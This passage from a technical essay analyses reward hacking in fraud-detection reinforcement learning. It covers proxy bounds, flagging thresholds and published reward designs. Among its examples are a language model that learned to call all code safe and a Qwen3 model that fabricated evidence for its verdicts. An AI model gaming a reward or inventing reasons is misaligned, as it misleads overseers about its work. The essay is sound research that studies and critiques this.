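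On this definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This standard is easier for a proxy to meet than that of Skalse and colleagues, because it compares the trained policy with one alternative instead of requiring the proxy to put every pair of policies in the right order.

The definition leads to a lower bound on the true reward. For any policy $\pi$ that never takes an action in a state where the reference policy never would,

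$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma_R}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\frac{\tilde J(\pi)-\tilde J(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})}\right)$$

The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, adds up $(\mu_\pi-\mu_{\text{ref}})^2/\mu_{\text{ref}}$ over all states and actions, so it is large when the new policy often does what the reference policy rarely did. The proof splits the standardised proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder. The remainder has variance $1-r^2$ under the reference policy. Changing the policy can raise the remainder's average by at most its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so any gain in proxy reward beyond that amount must come from an increase in the true reward.

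The fraud example shows both sides of this result. If the reference policy flags well and a transaction's state includes whether it is fraudulent, the correlation between the true reward and the proxy that ignores false alarms is 0.9997. It is this high because the reference policy raises few false alarms and each lowers the true reward only slightly. A bank that checked the proxy against its existing system would find the proxy almost perfect.

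Suppose a new policy catches 90 frauds and raises 500 false alarms. The proxy reward rises by 10 points, and the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 9.1. The actual gain is 9.2. If the new policy instead flags everything, the proxy reward rises by 20 points, but the bound allows a loss of up to 975, and the bank loses almost exactly that much. The tiny flaw in the correlation, harmless in the first case, permits this loss because the reference policy flags only 0.4% of legitimate transactions, while the new policy flags them all.

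Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst true reward that is consistent with a given correlation. Let $x$ be the standardised gain in proxy reward. Their bound on the standardised true gain is

$$r\,x-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})-x^2}$$

A little algebra shows that this bound is at least as strong as that of Laidlaw and colleagues and is positive for exactly the same policies. For a policy that flags everything, it equals the bank's actual loss of 974.8 points. Of all the true rewards that would fit the observed correlation, a penalty for each false alarm is the worst for that policy.

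These guarantees require knowing $r$, or at least a safe underestimate of it, but the true reward is hidden. In the example, computing the correlation required the cost of a false alarm, which was the missing term. The guarantees also depend on the condition on the reference policy. If the bank's trusted system never flags small payments, its records put no limit on the harm from flagging them, and Liu and colleagues note that the worst-case reward in such cases can be arbitrarily bad.

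The bound also does not hold for the usual KL penalty on action probabilities when decisions affect later ones. In an example from Laidlaw and colleagues, an insulin controller gives only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can give a general lower bound on true reward. When each decision stands alone, as with a single answer to a prompt or an unrelated transaction, penalising action probabilities is equivalent to penalising the states and actions the policy reaches. Even then, chi-squared penalises rare behaviour much more heavily than KL does.

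### Which comparison the designers care about

The impossibility theorem and the lower bound are compatible. On a rich set of policies, almost every useful proxy will rank some pair of policies wrongly, but optimisation can still improve on a trusted policy without encountering such a pair. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting either the available policies or the amount of optimisation. Laidlaw's bound does both by measuring how far a policy can move from the trusted one before its proxy gains stop being evidence of true gains.

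The guarantee may not cover a policy that is better on both rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments where such a policy exists but the bound is never positive. If criminals invent a scheme that the bank's trusted system never flags, a policy restricted to actions that system sometimes takes cannot learn to catch it.

What counts as a failure also depends on what the policy is compared with. In the fraud example, a policy that earns 30 points would be reward hacking by Laidlaw's definition, because the reference policy earns 75.8, but the bank would still be better off than with no fraud system. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) propose drawing the line between benefit and harm at the outcome if nobody deploys an agent. Flagging everything earns −899 points, which is below that line.

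An outcome can fall below the line without being a catastrophe, as when a robot knocks over a vase. Marklund and colleagues therefore measure how far the outcome falls towards a much lower value, the value of a world whose course is unrelated to what people want. An agent comes close to that value only if it undoes most of the good that past human effort or luck has brought about.

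## Why a reward for detection alone favours flagging everything

In the invented batch of 100,000 transactions, flagging everything scored best on the proxy and worst on the true reward. It would have scored best on the proxy with different numbers too, because that result follows from the rewards for the four possible outcomes of a decision. Those rewards determine how likely fraud must be before flagging has a higher expected reward than not flagging.

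### From four rewards to one threshold

Suppose a system has examined a transaction and puts the probability of fraud at $p$. Let $r_{TP}$ be the reward for a caught fraud, $r_{FP}$ for a false alarm, $r_{FN}$ for a missed fraud and $r_{TN}$ for passing a legitimate transaction. Flagging earns $p\,r_{TP}+(1-p)\,r_{FP}$ on average, and passing earns $p\,r_{FN}+(1-p)\,r_{TN}$. Flagging is at least as good when

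$$p\,(r_{TP}-r_{FN})\ \ge\ (1-p)\,(r_{TN}-r_{FP})$$

The left side is what flagging gains if the transaction is fraudulent, and the right side is what it loses if the transaction is legitimate, each weighted by its probability. The two sides are equal at the flagging threshold:

$$p^*=\frac{r_{TN}-r_{FP}}{(r_{TN}-r_{FP})+(r_{TP}-r_{FN})}$$

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule in terms of costs, and it applies to any choice between acting and not acting on a suspicion. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) describes a language model trained to either close security alerts or send them to an analyst. Closing a harmless alert earned 1 point and closing a real attack lost 1. Sending an attack to the analyst earned 0.5, and sending a harmless alert earned nothing. The threshold is therefore $1/(1+1.5)=0.4$, so the model earned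 the most on average by closing any alert with less than a 40% chance of being an attack.

The reward for detection alone sets $r_{TP}=1$ and the other three rewards to zero, which gives a threshold of $p^*=0/(0+1)=0$, so any chance of fraud makes flagging worthwhile. Neither a reward of 1,000 points for each caught fraud nor a penalty of 100 points for each missed fraud would change this, because the numerator would still be zero. Only a difference between the two rewards for legitimate transactions can raise the threshold.

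A reward for detection alone violates what Elkan calls a "reasonableness" condition, that a wrong label should always cost more than a right one. If a false alarm costs no more than correctly passing a transaction, while missing a fraud costs more than catching it, the optimal policy is to label everything as fraud.

If a transaction is certainly legitimate, flagging and passing it both earn zero. A perfect detector would therefore score the same as a policy that flags everything. Real detectors are almost never certain, so they give up a small chance of a point each time they pass a transaction.

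### When decisions affect each other

The derivation assumes that a decision affects neither the transactions that follow nor the rewards for them. The system can then maximise its total reward by choosing the better action for each transaction separately. *Auditable Machine Unlearning for Privacy-Compliant Ransomware Detection* (2026) states this assumption. Its agent labels software samples that arrive in a fixed order regardless of its decisions, so the task is a series of separate choices with immediate rewards.

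Some designs break the assumption. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Imbalanced Classification* (Lin, Chen and Qi, 2019), the samples also arrive regardless of the agent's decisions, but a training episode ends as soon as the agent misclassifies a rare case. If fraud is the rare case, missing a fraud also forfeits all the reward the rest of the episode would have brought. This increases $r_{TP}-r_{FN}$ and lowers the threshold. *Explainable Fraud Detection with Deep Symbolic Classification* (Visbeek, Acar and den Hengst, 2023) rewards a whole detection formula for its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The effect of one more false alarm on that score depends on all the other decisions, so no fixed set of four rewards reproduces it.

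Decisions at a real bank also affect each other. A flag may prevent further fraud on the same card, and a customer whose payment is wrongly blocked may switch to another bank. Accounting for these effects would not fix the reward for detection alone. The system would still lose no points when an honest customer left, and deterring a criminal would reduce the points it could earn later.

### The European card data

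Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015) published *creditcard*, a dataset that many fraud researchers use. It contains 284,807 transactions that European cardholders made over two days in September 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent and 284,315 were legitimate.

Suppose a good detector flags 437 of these transactions, of which 394 are fraudulent, for a recall of 80% and a precision of 90%. These figures are a little optimistic. Vimal and Wadhwa (2021), in *Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Payment Fraud*, tested several methods on the last fifth of the same data. Their own reinforcement learning agent reached 76% recall at 83% precision, and XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, reached 72% recall at 95% precision.

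The table compares the assumed detector with the two policies that ignore the transaction. The last column uses assumed costs to the bank of 100 for a missed fraud and 5 for a false alarm.

| Policy | Frauds caught | False alarms | Precision | Points for detection | Cost to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass everything | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 49,200 |
| Good detector | 394 | 43 | 90% | 394 | 10,015 |
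| Flag everything | 492 | 284,315 | 0.17% | 492 | 1,421,575 |

Flagging everything earns 98 more points than the detector, but it costs the bank about 140 times as much as the detector and about 29 times as much as having no fraud system.

This conclusion can hold even if the invented costs are inaccurate. If a missed fraud costs 100, flagging everything is cheaper than using the detector only when a false alarm costs less than about 0.034. An automatic message asking the customer to confirm a payment might cost that little, but a blocked payment or a call from an investigator would cost more.

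scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* uses more detailed values on the same data. Accepting a legitimate payment earns the bank 2% of the amount, accepting a fraudulent one loses the whole amount, refusing a fraud gains €50, and refusing a legitimate payment loses €5. On half of the transactions, refusing everything loses €698,490 and accepting everything gains €221,445. A simple statistical model that refuses payments above a 50% probability of fraud gains €244,920. Lowering its threshold to 3%, the value that worked best on the training half, raises the gain to €249,433.

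With these values, the threshold falls as the payment grows, from 8.0% for a payment of €10 to 4.5% for €100 and 2.3% for €1,000. Elkan likewise observes that it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. A low threshold therefore does not in itself mean the reward is faulty, and a sensible system will raise many more false alarms than one that flags only probable frauds.

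The right reward values are hard to set. According to the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Threshold-based metrics*, a missed fraud can also lead to more fraud on the same card, customer-service costs and damage to the company's reputation. A false alarm may cost no more than a phone call, but too many false alarms, or a card blocked by mistake, can lead to large losses. The cost of each false alarm therefore depends partly on how many others there are, and a fixed reward per decision doesn't account for this.

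### Why a small penalty is not enough

The obvious fix is to subtract a penalty $c$ for each false alarm. Flagging everything then scores $492-284{,}315\,c$, and the detector scores $394-43\,c$. The detector scores higher once $c$ exceeds about 0.00035, or one point per 2,900 false alarms, so a penalty just above that would be enough if these were the only two policies.

But training can find other policies. With this penalty, the threshold for flagging is $c/(1+c)$, which at $c=0.00035$ is only 0.035%. The average transaction in the data has a 0.17% chance of being fraudulent, about five times the threshold, so a system with no information about individual transactions would still get the highest expected reward by flagging them all.

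The number of transactions a better-informed system flags depends on how well it can separate them. Suppose it sorts the European data into four groups by risk. The first contains the 437 transactions that the good detector flags, and the other three are invented.

| Risk group | Transactions | Frauds | Share fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 437 | 394 | 90% |
| Raised | 2,000 | 50 | 2.5% |
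| Ordinary | 20,000 | 30 | 0.15% |
| Very low | 262,370 | 18 | 0.007% |

The best policy flags every group whose share of fraud is above the threshold. The next table gives the result for several penalties, again with costs of 100 for a missed fraud and 5 for a false alarm.

| Penalty $c$ | Threshold | Transactions flagged | Cost to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 284,807 | 1,421,575 |
| 0.00035 | 0.035% | 22,437 | 111,615 |
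| 0.01 | 1.0% | 2,437 | 14,765 |
| 0.05 | 4.8% | 437 | 10,015 |
| 10 | 91% | 0 | 49,200 |

With a penalty of $c=0.00035$, the best-scoring policy flags about 50 times as many transactions as the good detector, and 98% of its flags are false alarms. This policy costs the bank more than twice as much as passing every transaction. A penalty of 0.05 matches the ratio of the bank's own costs, 5 to 100. At a penalty of 10, even the riskiest group is not worth flagging.

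Designers can also misjudge the threshold by looking only at the penalties. *SA-DRL* (2026) describes a ransomware detector that loses 2 points for a missed attack and 0.5 for a false alarm, a ratio of four to one. But correct decisions also earn reward, and the paper estimates that the effective pressure against misses is only about twice that against false alarms. This reward cut the rate of missed attacks by 43% and raised the false-positive rate by 0.20 percentage points, compared with one that did not penalise misses more heavily. Even that small an increase would add about 570 false alarms in the European card data, more than the total number of frauds.

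Some training methods also respond weakly to the size of a penalty. GRPO, a common policy-gradient method for language models, makes several attempts at the same input and rescales each reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose four of eight attempts flag a legitimate transaction and the other four pass it. The rewards are $-c$ and 0, but rescaling turns them into −1 and 1, whether $c$ is 0.05 or 5. The same happens to rewards for fraudulent transactions, so with only two actions, training behaves much as if $c$ were 1. Canale partly attributes the mixed results of a five-fold penalty for closing real attacks to this effect.

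### The opposite failure: passing everything

A designer might try to avoid over-flagging by rewarding every correct decision equally, which amounts to training for accuracy. The system then does best by flagging only transactions with a fraud probability above 50%. If it cannot find any, its best policy is to pass everything. In the European data, passing everything is correct 99.83% of the time, only 0.12 percentage points below the good detector's 99.95%.

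The Fraud Detection Handbook gives an example with ten transactions, two of them fraudulent. A system that passes all ten is right 80% of the time, and so is one that catches both frauds but raises two false alarms, although most banks would much prefer the second. Elkan describes the same failure in C4.5, a widely used program for building decision trees. When every class but one is rare, C4.5 often cuts the tree back until only a rule assigning every case to the common class remains.

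A model may learn to flag nothing even when the cases it should flag are common. *VULPO* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to find security flaws in computer code. The dataset paired each flawed function with its repaired version, so half the examples contained a flaw. In one experiment, the reward depended on naming the correct type of flaw, which is much harder than saying that there is none, and the model learned to call every sample safe.

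A small change to the threshold calculation accounts for this. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and the model names the right type for a quarter of the flawed samples. If $p$ is the probability of a flaw, reporting one earns $p/4$ on average, and calling the code safe earns $1-p$. Reporting has the higher average reward only if $p$ is above 80%, and a weak detector may rarely be that confident.

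### The same omission in a learned reward

Leaving the false-alarm penalty out of a reward is equivalent to removing every legitimate transaction from a classifier's training data. Elkan proved that a classifier with a threshold of 50% can be made to use another threshold $p^*$ by multiplying the number of legitimate examples in its training data by $p^*/(1-p^*)$. For a reward with a penalty of $c$ per false alarm, this factor is $c$, so a penalty of 0.05 corresponds to keeping one legitimate transaction in 20.

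Now suppose the bank trains a reward model on investigators' ratings, but asks them to rate only frauds that the system caught. They might rate stopping a large fraud higher than stopping a small one. A reward model that scores each false alarm at zero can fit these ratings as well as one that scores each false alarm at −5, because the ratings include no false alarms.

This gap is wider than the one in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), where a faulty program that passes the tests earns the same reward as a correct one. The ratings of caught fraud do not score false alarms.

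How the reward model scores false alarms then depends on how it extrapolates. If every rated flag received a good rating, a model that scores all flags highly fits the data, and the policy will flag everything as long as passing a transaction scores lower. The model might instead give lower scores to flags on transactions that don't resemble the rated frauds. This would make the policy more selective, but only by luck, because the ratings contain no information about the harm of a false alarm or the value of passing a legitimate payment. A bank can create a similar gap in its data when it blocks payments, because it may not find out whether they were fraudulent.

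### How far this counts as reward hacking

The fraud reward is hackable under the definition of Skalse and colleagues and, like the bicycle reward, leaves out a loss. The damage could also follow the pattern of overoptimisation. A policy that starts by passing nearly everything learns only from the frauds it catches, most of which are in the highest risk group. It would probably learn to flag that group first, cutting the bank's costs from 49,200 to about 10,000. If the bank stopped training then, it might conclude that its reward worked. With further training, flagging would spread to the other groups and costs would climb to 1.42 million while the proxy reward continued to rise.

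Unlike most reward hacking, the fraud case does not require the policy to discover a hidden flaw, because the policy only has to take one of its two actions, flagging, more often. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies policies judged by a language model and notes that training can reinforce an exploit only if the policy produces it and the judge rewards it. Of 174,760 responses from the policy before training, only 19 contained any of 14 kinds of exploit. By contrast, a fraud policy that begins by flagging at random flags about 142,000 legitimate transactions in its first pass through the European data.

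*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes reward hacking as typically resulting from reward models that rely on spurious features, such as length, instead of real quality. But a reward for detection correctly counts caught fraud, which is a real part of what the bank wants. The policy also needs little ability to exploit this reward, because it can reach the maximum score by flagging every transaction, whatever its details. In Pan and colleagues' traffic task, by contrast, only the larger networks found the harmful strategy.

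Some people would therefore call this a badly written objective and reserve "reward hacking" for behaviour that the designers could not easily have foreseen, but Li and colleagues apply the term to an equally simple policy, their model that called all code safe. The difference matters more for prevention than for naming. A designer can find the fault in a written fraud reward before any training by putting four numbers into the threshold formula. A learned reward may have no such numbers to inspect, but a designer can still check whether the training data include rated examples of all four outcomes.

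## Published reward functions for fraud detection and what the policies did

A designer can calculate a reward's flagging threshold before training, but a trained policy may not follow it. Three published systems allow a comparison. A Mastercard team trained agents to approve or decline card payments, eBay trained one to block purchases at two stages, and researchers in Hong Kong trained language models to judge online orders. All three systems learned from past transactions with known outcomes. None of the papers gives the threshold its reward implies, so the thresholds below were calculated from the published rewards using the formula for $p^*$.

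### A reward scaled to the rarity of fraud

One of the rewards that Mastercard tested came from Lin and colleagues, who designed it in 2019 for any task with a rare class. The agent gains one point for classifying a rare case correctly and loses one for getting it wrong. For common cases it gains or loses a smaller amount, $\lambda$. If fraud is the rare class, the threshold is

$$p^*=\frac{2\lambda}{2\lambda+2}=\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

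Lin and colleagues recommend setting $\lambda$ to the number of rare cases divided by the number of common ones. The threshold then equals the base rate, so the best policy flags every transaction that is riskier than average. Flagging everything and passing everything both earn zero, because the two classes carry the same total weight.

The recommendation comes from experiments on images and film reviews, not fraud. Lin and colleagues removed most examples of one class from the training data and tried values of $\lambda$ from one-twentieth to 20 times the recommended value. The recommended value worked best. However, several of their test sets contained equal numbers of both classes. On such a test, flagging every case that is riskier than the training average maximises accuracy, so the formula predicts their result.

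A bank's payments have no such balance, because fraud is as rare in deployment as in training. In the four invented risk groups for the European card data, this rule flags 2,437 payments, of which 1,993 are legitimate.

### Mastercard's comparison of three rewards

Vimal and Wadhwa tested the recommended version of this reward, a version with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.1, and a reward of their own with two parts. The first part is monetary. Approving a genuine payment earns 2% of the logarithm of the amount, and declining it loses as much. Stopping a fraud earns the whole logarithm, and approving one loses it. The 2% stands for the fee that a card-issuing bank keeps. The logarithm cancels out of the threshold, which is $0.02/1.02$, or about 2.0%, for a payment of any size above one dollar. (Below one dollar the logarithm is negative, so the formula as printed would reward the wrong decisions.)

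The second part rewards a balance between two error rates. With $d$ for the share of genuine payments declined and $f$ for the share of frauds approved, both over the last 4,000 transactions, it adds

$$\frac18\cdot\frac{(1+b^2)(1-d)(1-f)}{b^2(1-d)+(1-f)}$$

at every step. The constant $b$ was 0.5, which gives more weight to approving genuine payments. A policy that declines everything gets nothing from this part, and neither does one that approves everything. But it has little influence on any single decision, since one payment hardly changes a rate over 4,000. At the error rates that the agent reached, one more false alarm costs it about 0.001 points through the balance, compared with 0.18 through the monetary part for a \$100 payment.

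The agents learned by deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the future reward of each action and the agent takes the action with the higher estimate. They trained on the first 70% of IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of 590,540 online purchases, 3.5% of them fraudulent. The table shows their decisions on the last 20%.

| Reward | Implied threshold | Payments declined | Genuine payments declined | Fraud stopped |
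|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastercard's own | 2.0% (monetary part) | 2.5% | \$146,196 | \$128,177 |
| Lin's, recommended $\lambda$ | 3.5% | 4.5% | \$651,355 | \$217,989 |
| Lin's, $\lambda=0.1$ | 9.1% | 6.9% | \$1,479,935 | \$286,429 |

The higher an agent's threshold, the more payments it declined, although a higher threshold should lead to fewer declines. The agent with the highest threshold declined 9.5% of genuine spending, ten times as much as Mastercard's own agent. At least some of these agents were therefore far from the policy that would have earned the most reward.

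The training method may be part of the reason. The agents discounted later rewards by only 1% per step, so each estimate included rewards from roughly the next hundred payments, which the current decision hardly affects. With $\lambda=0.1$, those rewards could add up to 13 points, whereas approving a genuine payment instead of declining it was worth 0.2, so a small error in the estimate could easily reverse the decision. Lin and colleagues had discounted later rewards by 90% per step and had ended an episode whenever the agent missed a rare case, a rule that Mastercard dropped. Chance may also have contributed, since the paper gives only one result per reward function.

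Mastercard's own agent also responded more strongly to the balance term than expected from this calculation. Raising $b$ from 0.5 to 3 increased the share of payments declined from 2.5% to 4.0%, lowered precision from 48% to 35%, and raised recall from 35% to 41%.

Whether the third agent declined too many payments depends on what each declined payment costs the bank. Suppose the bank earns 2% of every genuine payment it approves, loses the full amount of every fraud it approves, and suffers no other harm. The three agents then lose about \$172,000, \$92,000 and \$40,000 on the test payments, so the agent that declined the most does best. Fraud makes up 3.8% of the money in these payments, which a 2% fee cannot cover, so the bank would do better still by declining everything and losing nothing. But mass declines can also drive customers away, prompt complaints and take up investigators' time,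 and the 2% fee doesn't account for these harms.

On the European card data, Mastercard's reward implies a threshold of 2.0%, and its agent declined 0.12% of payments. Lin's recommended version implies a threshold of 0.17%, and its agent declined 0.09%. Lin's version with $\lambda=0.1$ implies a threshold of 9.1%, and its agent declined 0.05%. The two versions of Lin's reward are now in the predicted order, but Mastercard's agent still declined more payments than the agent trained on Lin's recommended version, which has the lowest threshold.

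The dollar figures for this dataset are less informative because one large payment can dominate them. The agent with Lin's recommended $\lambda$ declined \$25,691 of genuine payments, and Mastercard's declined \$1,398. The first sum is almost certainly a single payment, since Dang and Tran (2021), in *Machine Learning Based on Resampling Approaches and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the largest amount in the data as 25,691.16. A single wrongly declined payment also fits that agent's precision of 98%.

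### eBay's two-stage system

*LLM-Enhanced Self-Evolving Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can block a purchase before the card issuer checks it or after the issuer approves it. The policy is a small network that receives four risk scores from eBay's existing models and an indicator of which stage the purchase has reached. eBay prefers to stop fraud before the issuer's check.

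The researchers derived their first reward from a business rule that fraud should make up more than a share $\alpha$ of the money blocked at each stage. With $TP$ for the value of blocked fraud and $FP$ for the value of blocked genuine purchases, the rule can be rearranged:

$$\frac{TP}{TP+FP}>\alpha\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad(1-\alpha)\,TP-\alpha\,FP>0$$

The left side of the second inequality became the reward. (The paper prints $PP$ in place of $FP$ there, apparently by mistake.) Blocking a dollar with probability $p$ of being fraudulent earns $p-\alpha$ on average, and passing it earns nothing, so the threshold for blocking is $\alpha$. The paper does not give the values of $\alpha$ but says the second stage has the higher one.

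This reward is stricter than the rule behind it because it applies the limit $\alpha$ to each block instead of to the average over all blocks. If $\alpha$ is 30%, the best policy approves a purchase with a 20% chance of fraud, even when its earlier blocks were so accurate that wrongly blocking this one would leave the average well above 30%.

Qu and colleagues then had language models write the rewards. In each of about 60 rounds, a model wrote around ten reward functions as code. The researchers trained a policy with each, kept the reward whose policy did best, and described the results to the model before the next round. The model was given no example rewards in the zero-shot version and human-written ones in the few-shot version. The table gives the values in two published reward functions by Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, with thresholds that treat each stage as a separate decision.

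| Reward | Stage | Caught fraud | Missed fraud | False alarm | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | First | 1.2 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 5.6% |
| Zero-shot | Second | 0.9 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 6.7% |
| Few-shot | First | 1.15 | −0.17 | −0.007 | 0.5% |
| Few-shot | Second | 0.9 | −0.09 | −0.002 | 0.2% |

The few-shot reward comes close to rewarding detection alone. At the first stage, one dollar of caught fraud offsets about 167 dollars of blocked genuine purchases. Fraud was 1.3% of the training transactions, well above both few-shot thresholds. If fraud made up a similar share of the money, a policy that could not tell fraud from genuine purchases would have earned more reward by blocking every transaction than by passing every one. Under the zero-shot reward, the same policy would have earned more by passing them all.

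The stages are linked because a purchase that passes the first can still be blocked at the second. If the probability of fraud stays the same between stages, the best policy under the few-shot reward lets a purchase with a 0.5% risk through the first stage and blocks it at the second, where the penalty for a false alarm is smaller. Overall, this policy blocks every purchase with a risk above about 0.2%. Under the zero-shot reward, the overall threshold is about 4.3%, which is lower than the threshold for either stage alone because a fraud that passes both stages is penalized twice.

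The zero-shot reward also multiplies everything by the value of the purchase, then divides by that value again in its last line. It therefore penalizes a missed fraud of \$1,000 no more than a missed fraud of \$10, although eBay judged the policies by the money involved.

### Why precision at fixed recall hides over-flagging

Vimal and Wadhwa scored the agents' own decisions, so the Mastercard results show how often each agent declined payments. Qu and colleagues instead used each policy's probability of blocking as a risk score. They searched for cut-offs on that score, one per stage, that caught a chosen share of the fraudulent money, and then measured precision. The table gives the results on 522,105 transactions from the second half of September 2023. The last two columns are for the policies trained on Mixtral's rewards.

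| Recall, by value | Existing model | Human reward | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 66.6% | 69.7% | 72.7% | 73.4% |
| 85% | 58.8% | 64.2% | 69.6% | 70.7% |
| 90% | 51.3% | 55.7% | 57.4% | 58.0% |

At 80% recall, eBay's existing model blocks about \$50 of genuine purchases for every \$100 of fraud it stops, while the few-shot policy blocks about \$36. The policy is therefore better at telling fraud from genuine purchases, but this comparison does not show how many purchases it would block if it made its own decisions.

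Precision at 80% recall does not change if a policy's blocking probabilities all rise but keep their order. Suppose one policy gives a 90% probability of blocking to 12 purchases, eight of them fraudulent, and 10% to another 988, two of them fraudulent. A second policy gives the same two groups 99% and 80%. If both policies block every purchase with a probability above 50%, the first blocks 12 and the second blocks all 1,000. To measure precision at 80% recall, however, an evaluator sets a new cut-off for each policy, between its two probabilities. Both policies then catch eight of the ten frauds with 12 blocks, a precision of 67%.

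This may also explain why the search kept such a small penalty for false alarms. Qu and colleagues asked the language models to reduce false alarms but chose between rewards by precision at fixed recall. A reward that made its policy block nearly everything would not have scored lower in that comparison, provided the policy still ranked purchases well. The zero-shot and few-shot rewards have first-stage thresholds that differ about tenfold, yet their results are within 1.2 percentage points of each other at every level of recall.

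The table also gives a rough idea of how far the few-shot reward would push a policy that followed it exactly. To go from 85% to 90% recall, the few-shot policy has to block about \$30 of genuine purchases for each additional \$5 of fraud, so fraud is about 14% of the money in those additional blocks. A policy with a threshold of 0.5% or less would also block much safer purchases, and its precision would fall below any figure in the table.

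It is unknown whether the trained policy did this. eBay's prompts gave the language model the number of purchases each policy blocked at each stage, but the paper does not report those numbers. The Mastercard agents show that the threshold alone is not a reliable guide to what a policy does. The paper reports a production response time of under 50 milliseconds, but no results from live decisions.

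Part of the gain over the existing model may have come from better information, because the policy could use scores from before and after the issuer's check, while the existing model used only its score from before. The comparison between rewards is fairer, since all the policies had both sets of scores. The policy also outperformed the existing model in a second test on 6.2 million transactions from November 2023 to April 2024. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2025 method on newer data, where its precision averaged 42.5%, against 39.0% for the production model.

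### Language models trained on balanced data

The Hong Kong system is meant to prevent the opposite failure, which is passing every order. In *Reinforcement Learning of Large Language Models for Interpretable Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 language models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on orders from a Chinese payment company. (This is not the Lin of the 2019 reward.) A model reads the details of an order, lists signs of risk and signs of trust, and gives a verdict. It earns 2.5 points if the verdict matches the bank's label and one point for using the required format.

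Since a correct verdict earns the same for fraudulent and genuine orders, the threshold for flagging an order is a 50% probability of fraud. The Hong Kong researchers recognised that on ordinary data this reward favours passing every order. They therefore used a training set of 4,900 orders, 47% of them fraudulent, so that a model that passed everything would be right only 53% of the time. The 5,000 test orders came from the following six months, and 9.6% were fraudulent.

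Balancing the data is equivalent to lowering the threshold, by Elkan's result on changing the mix of training examples. A model that had learned the training task perfectly would flag any test order with more than about an 11% chance of fraud.

| Model | Recall before | Recall after | False-alarm rate before | False-alarm rate after | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37% | 43% | 34% | 11% | 31% |
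| Qwen3-8B | 84% | 43% | 79% | 10% | 31% |
| Qwen3-14B | 53% | 46% | 50% | 13% | 28% |

Here the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine orders that the model flagged. Qwen3-8B already flagged about 80% of all orders before training, and reinforcement learning reduced this over-flagging. Before training, none of the three models could tell fraud from genuine orders much better than chance, since each flagged almost as large a share of the genuine orders as of the fraudulent ones. For Qwen3-8B, training widened the gap between these two shares from 5 percentage points to about 33, so the model became better at recognising fraud as well as more reluctant to flag orders.

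For Qwen3-8B, training removed about 3,136 false alarms from the test and let through about 201 more frauds. The reduction in false alarms is worth the lost recall if a false alarm costs more than about a sixteenth as much as a missed fraud. It is not worth it at the costs assumed earlier for the European data, 5 for a false alarm and 100 for a missed fraud. At those costs, flagging every order would be cheaper than using either version of the model. The researchers judged the models by F1 score, assuming that both kinds of error cost about the same.

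That conclusion depends on the unusually high share of fraud in the test, 9.6%. The researchers describe this as close to the real rate, but only 0.13% of transactions in eBay's six-month test were fraudulent. At 0.13%, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, only about one in 180 transactions flagged by the trained Qwen3-8B would be fraudulent. The study compared its models only with other language models, so it does not show whether they would beat a conventional fraud detector.

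The trained models' behavior depended on more than the reward. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers kept the same training orders but listed known warning signs in the prompt and required short answers. Qwen3-8B then flagged 23% of genuine orders and caught 33% of the fraud, worse on both counts than the model that could reason freely.

### Whether the fabricated reasons were reward hacking

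The researchers also checked whether the models' reasons were true. A larger language model, Qwen3-235B, compared each response with the order and failed it if it contained any factual error. The two smaller models passed more than 80% of the time both before and after training, but the 14-billion-parameter model's pass rate fell by 46.7 percentage points.

The Hong Kong researchers interpret this as reward hacking. In their view, the largest model used its fluency to invent convincing evidence for its verdicts, putting persuasiveness ahead of truth to maximise the reward. This explanation does not fit the reward well, because the reward depended on the verdict and the format and did not measure whether the reasons were true or convincing. An invented warning sign could raise the score only if it led the model to the right verdict more often.

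The test results show no sign of such a benefit. When the scores are reweighted to match the training mix of fraudulent and genuine orders, all three trained models give the right verdict about 68% of the time, though one invented more evidence than the other two, which remained mostly truthful. This evidence is indirect because the models also differ in size. A better test would compare the 14-billion-parameter model's verdicts when its reasons were true with its verdicts when they were false.

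A simpler explanation is that the reward did not depend on the reasons, and training let them drift. The method reinforces a response as a whole, so a correct verdict also makes the accompanying reasons more likely, including any false ones. The published training objective also has no KL penalty to limit such drift. Later in the paper, the researchers similarly propose that intense training on a narrow task may have overwritten abilities that kept the larger model's statements factual. Neither explanation fully accounts for Qwen3-8B, whose reasons stayed mostly accurate even though it usually gave them after the verdict, when they could not have influenced it.

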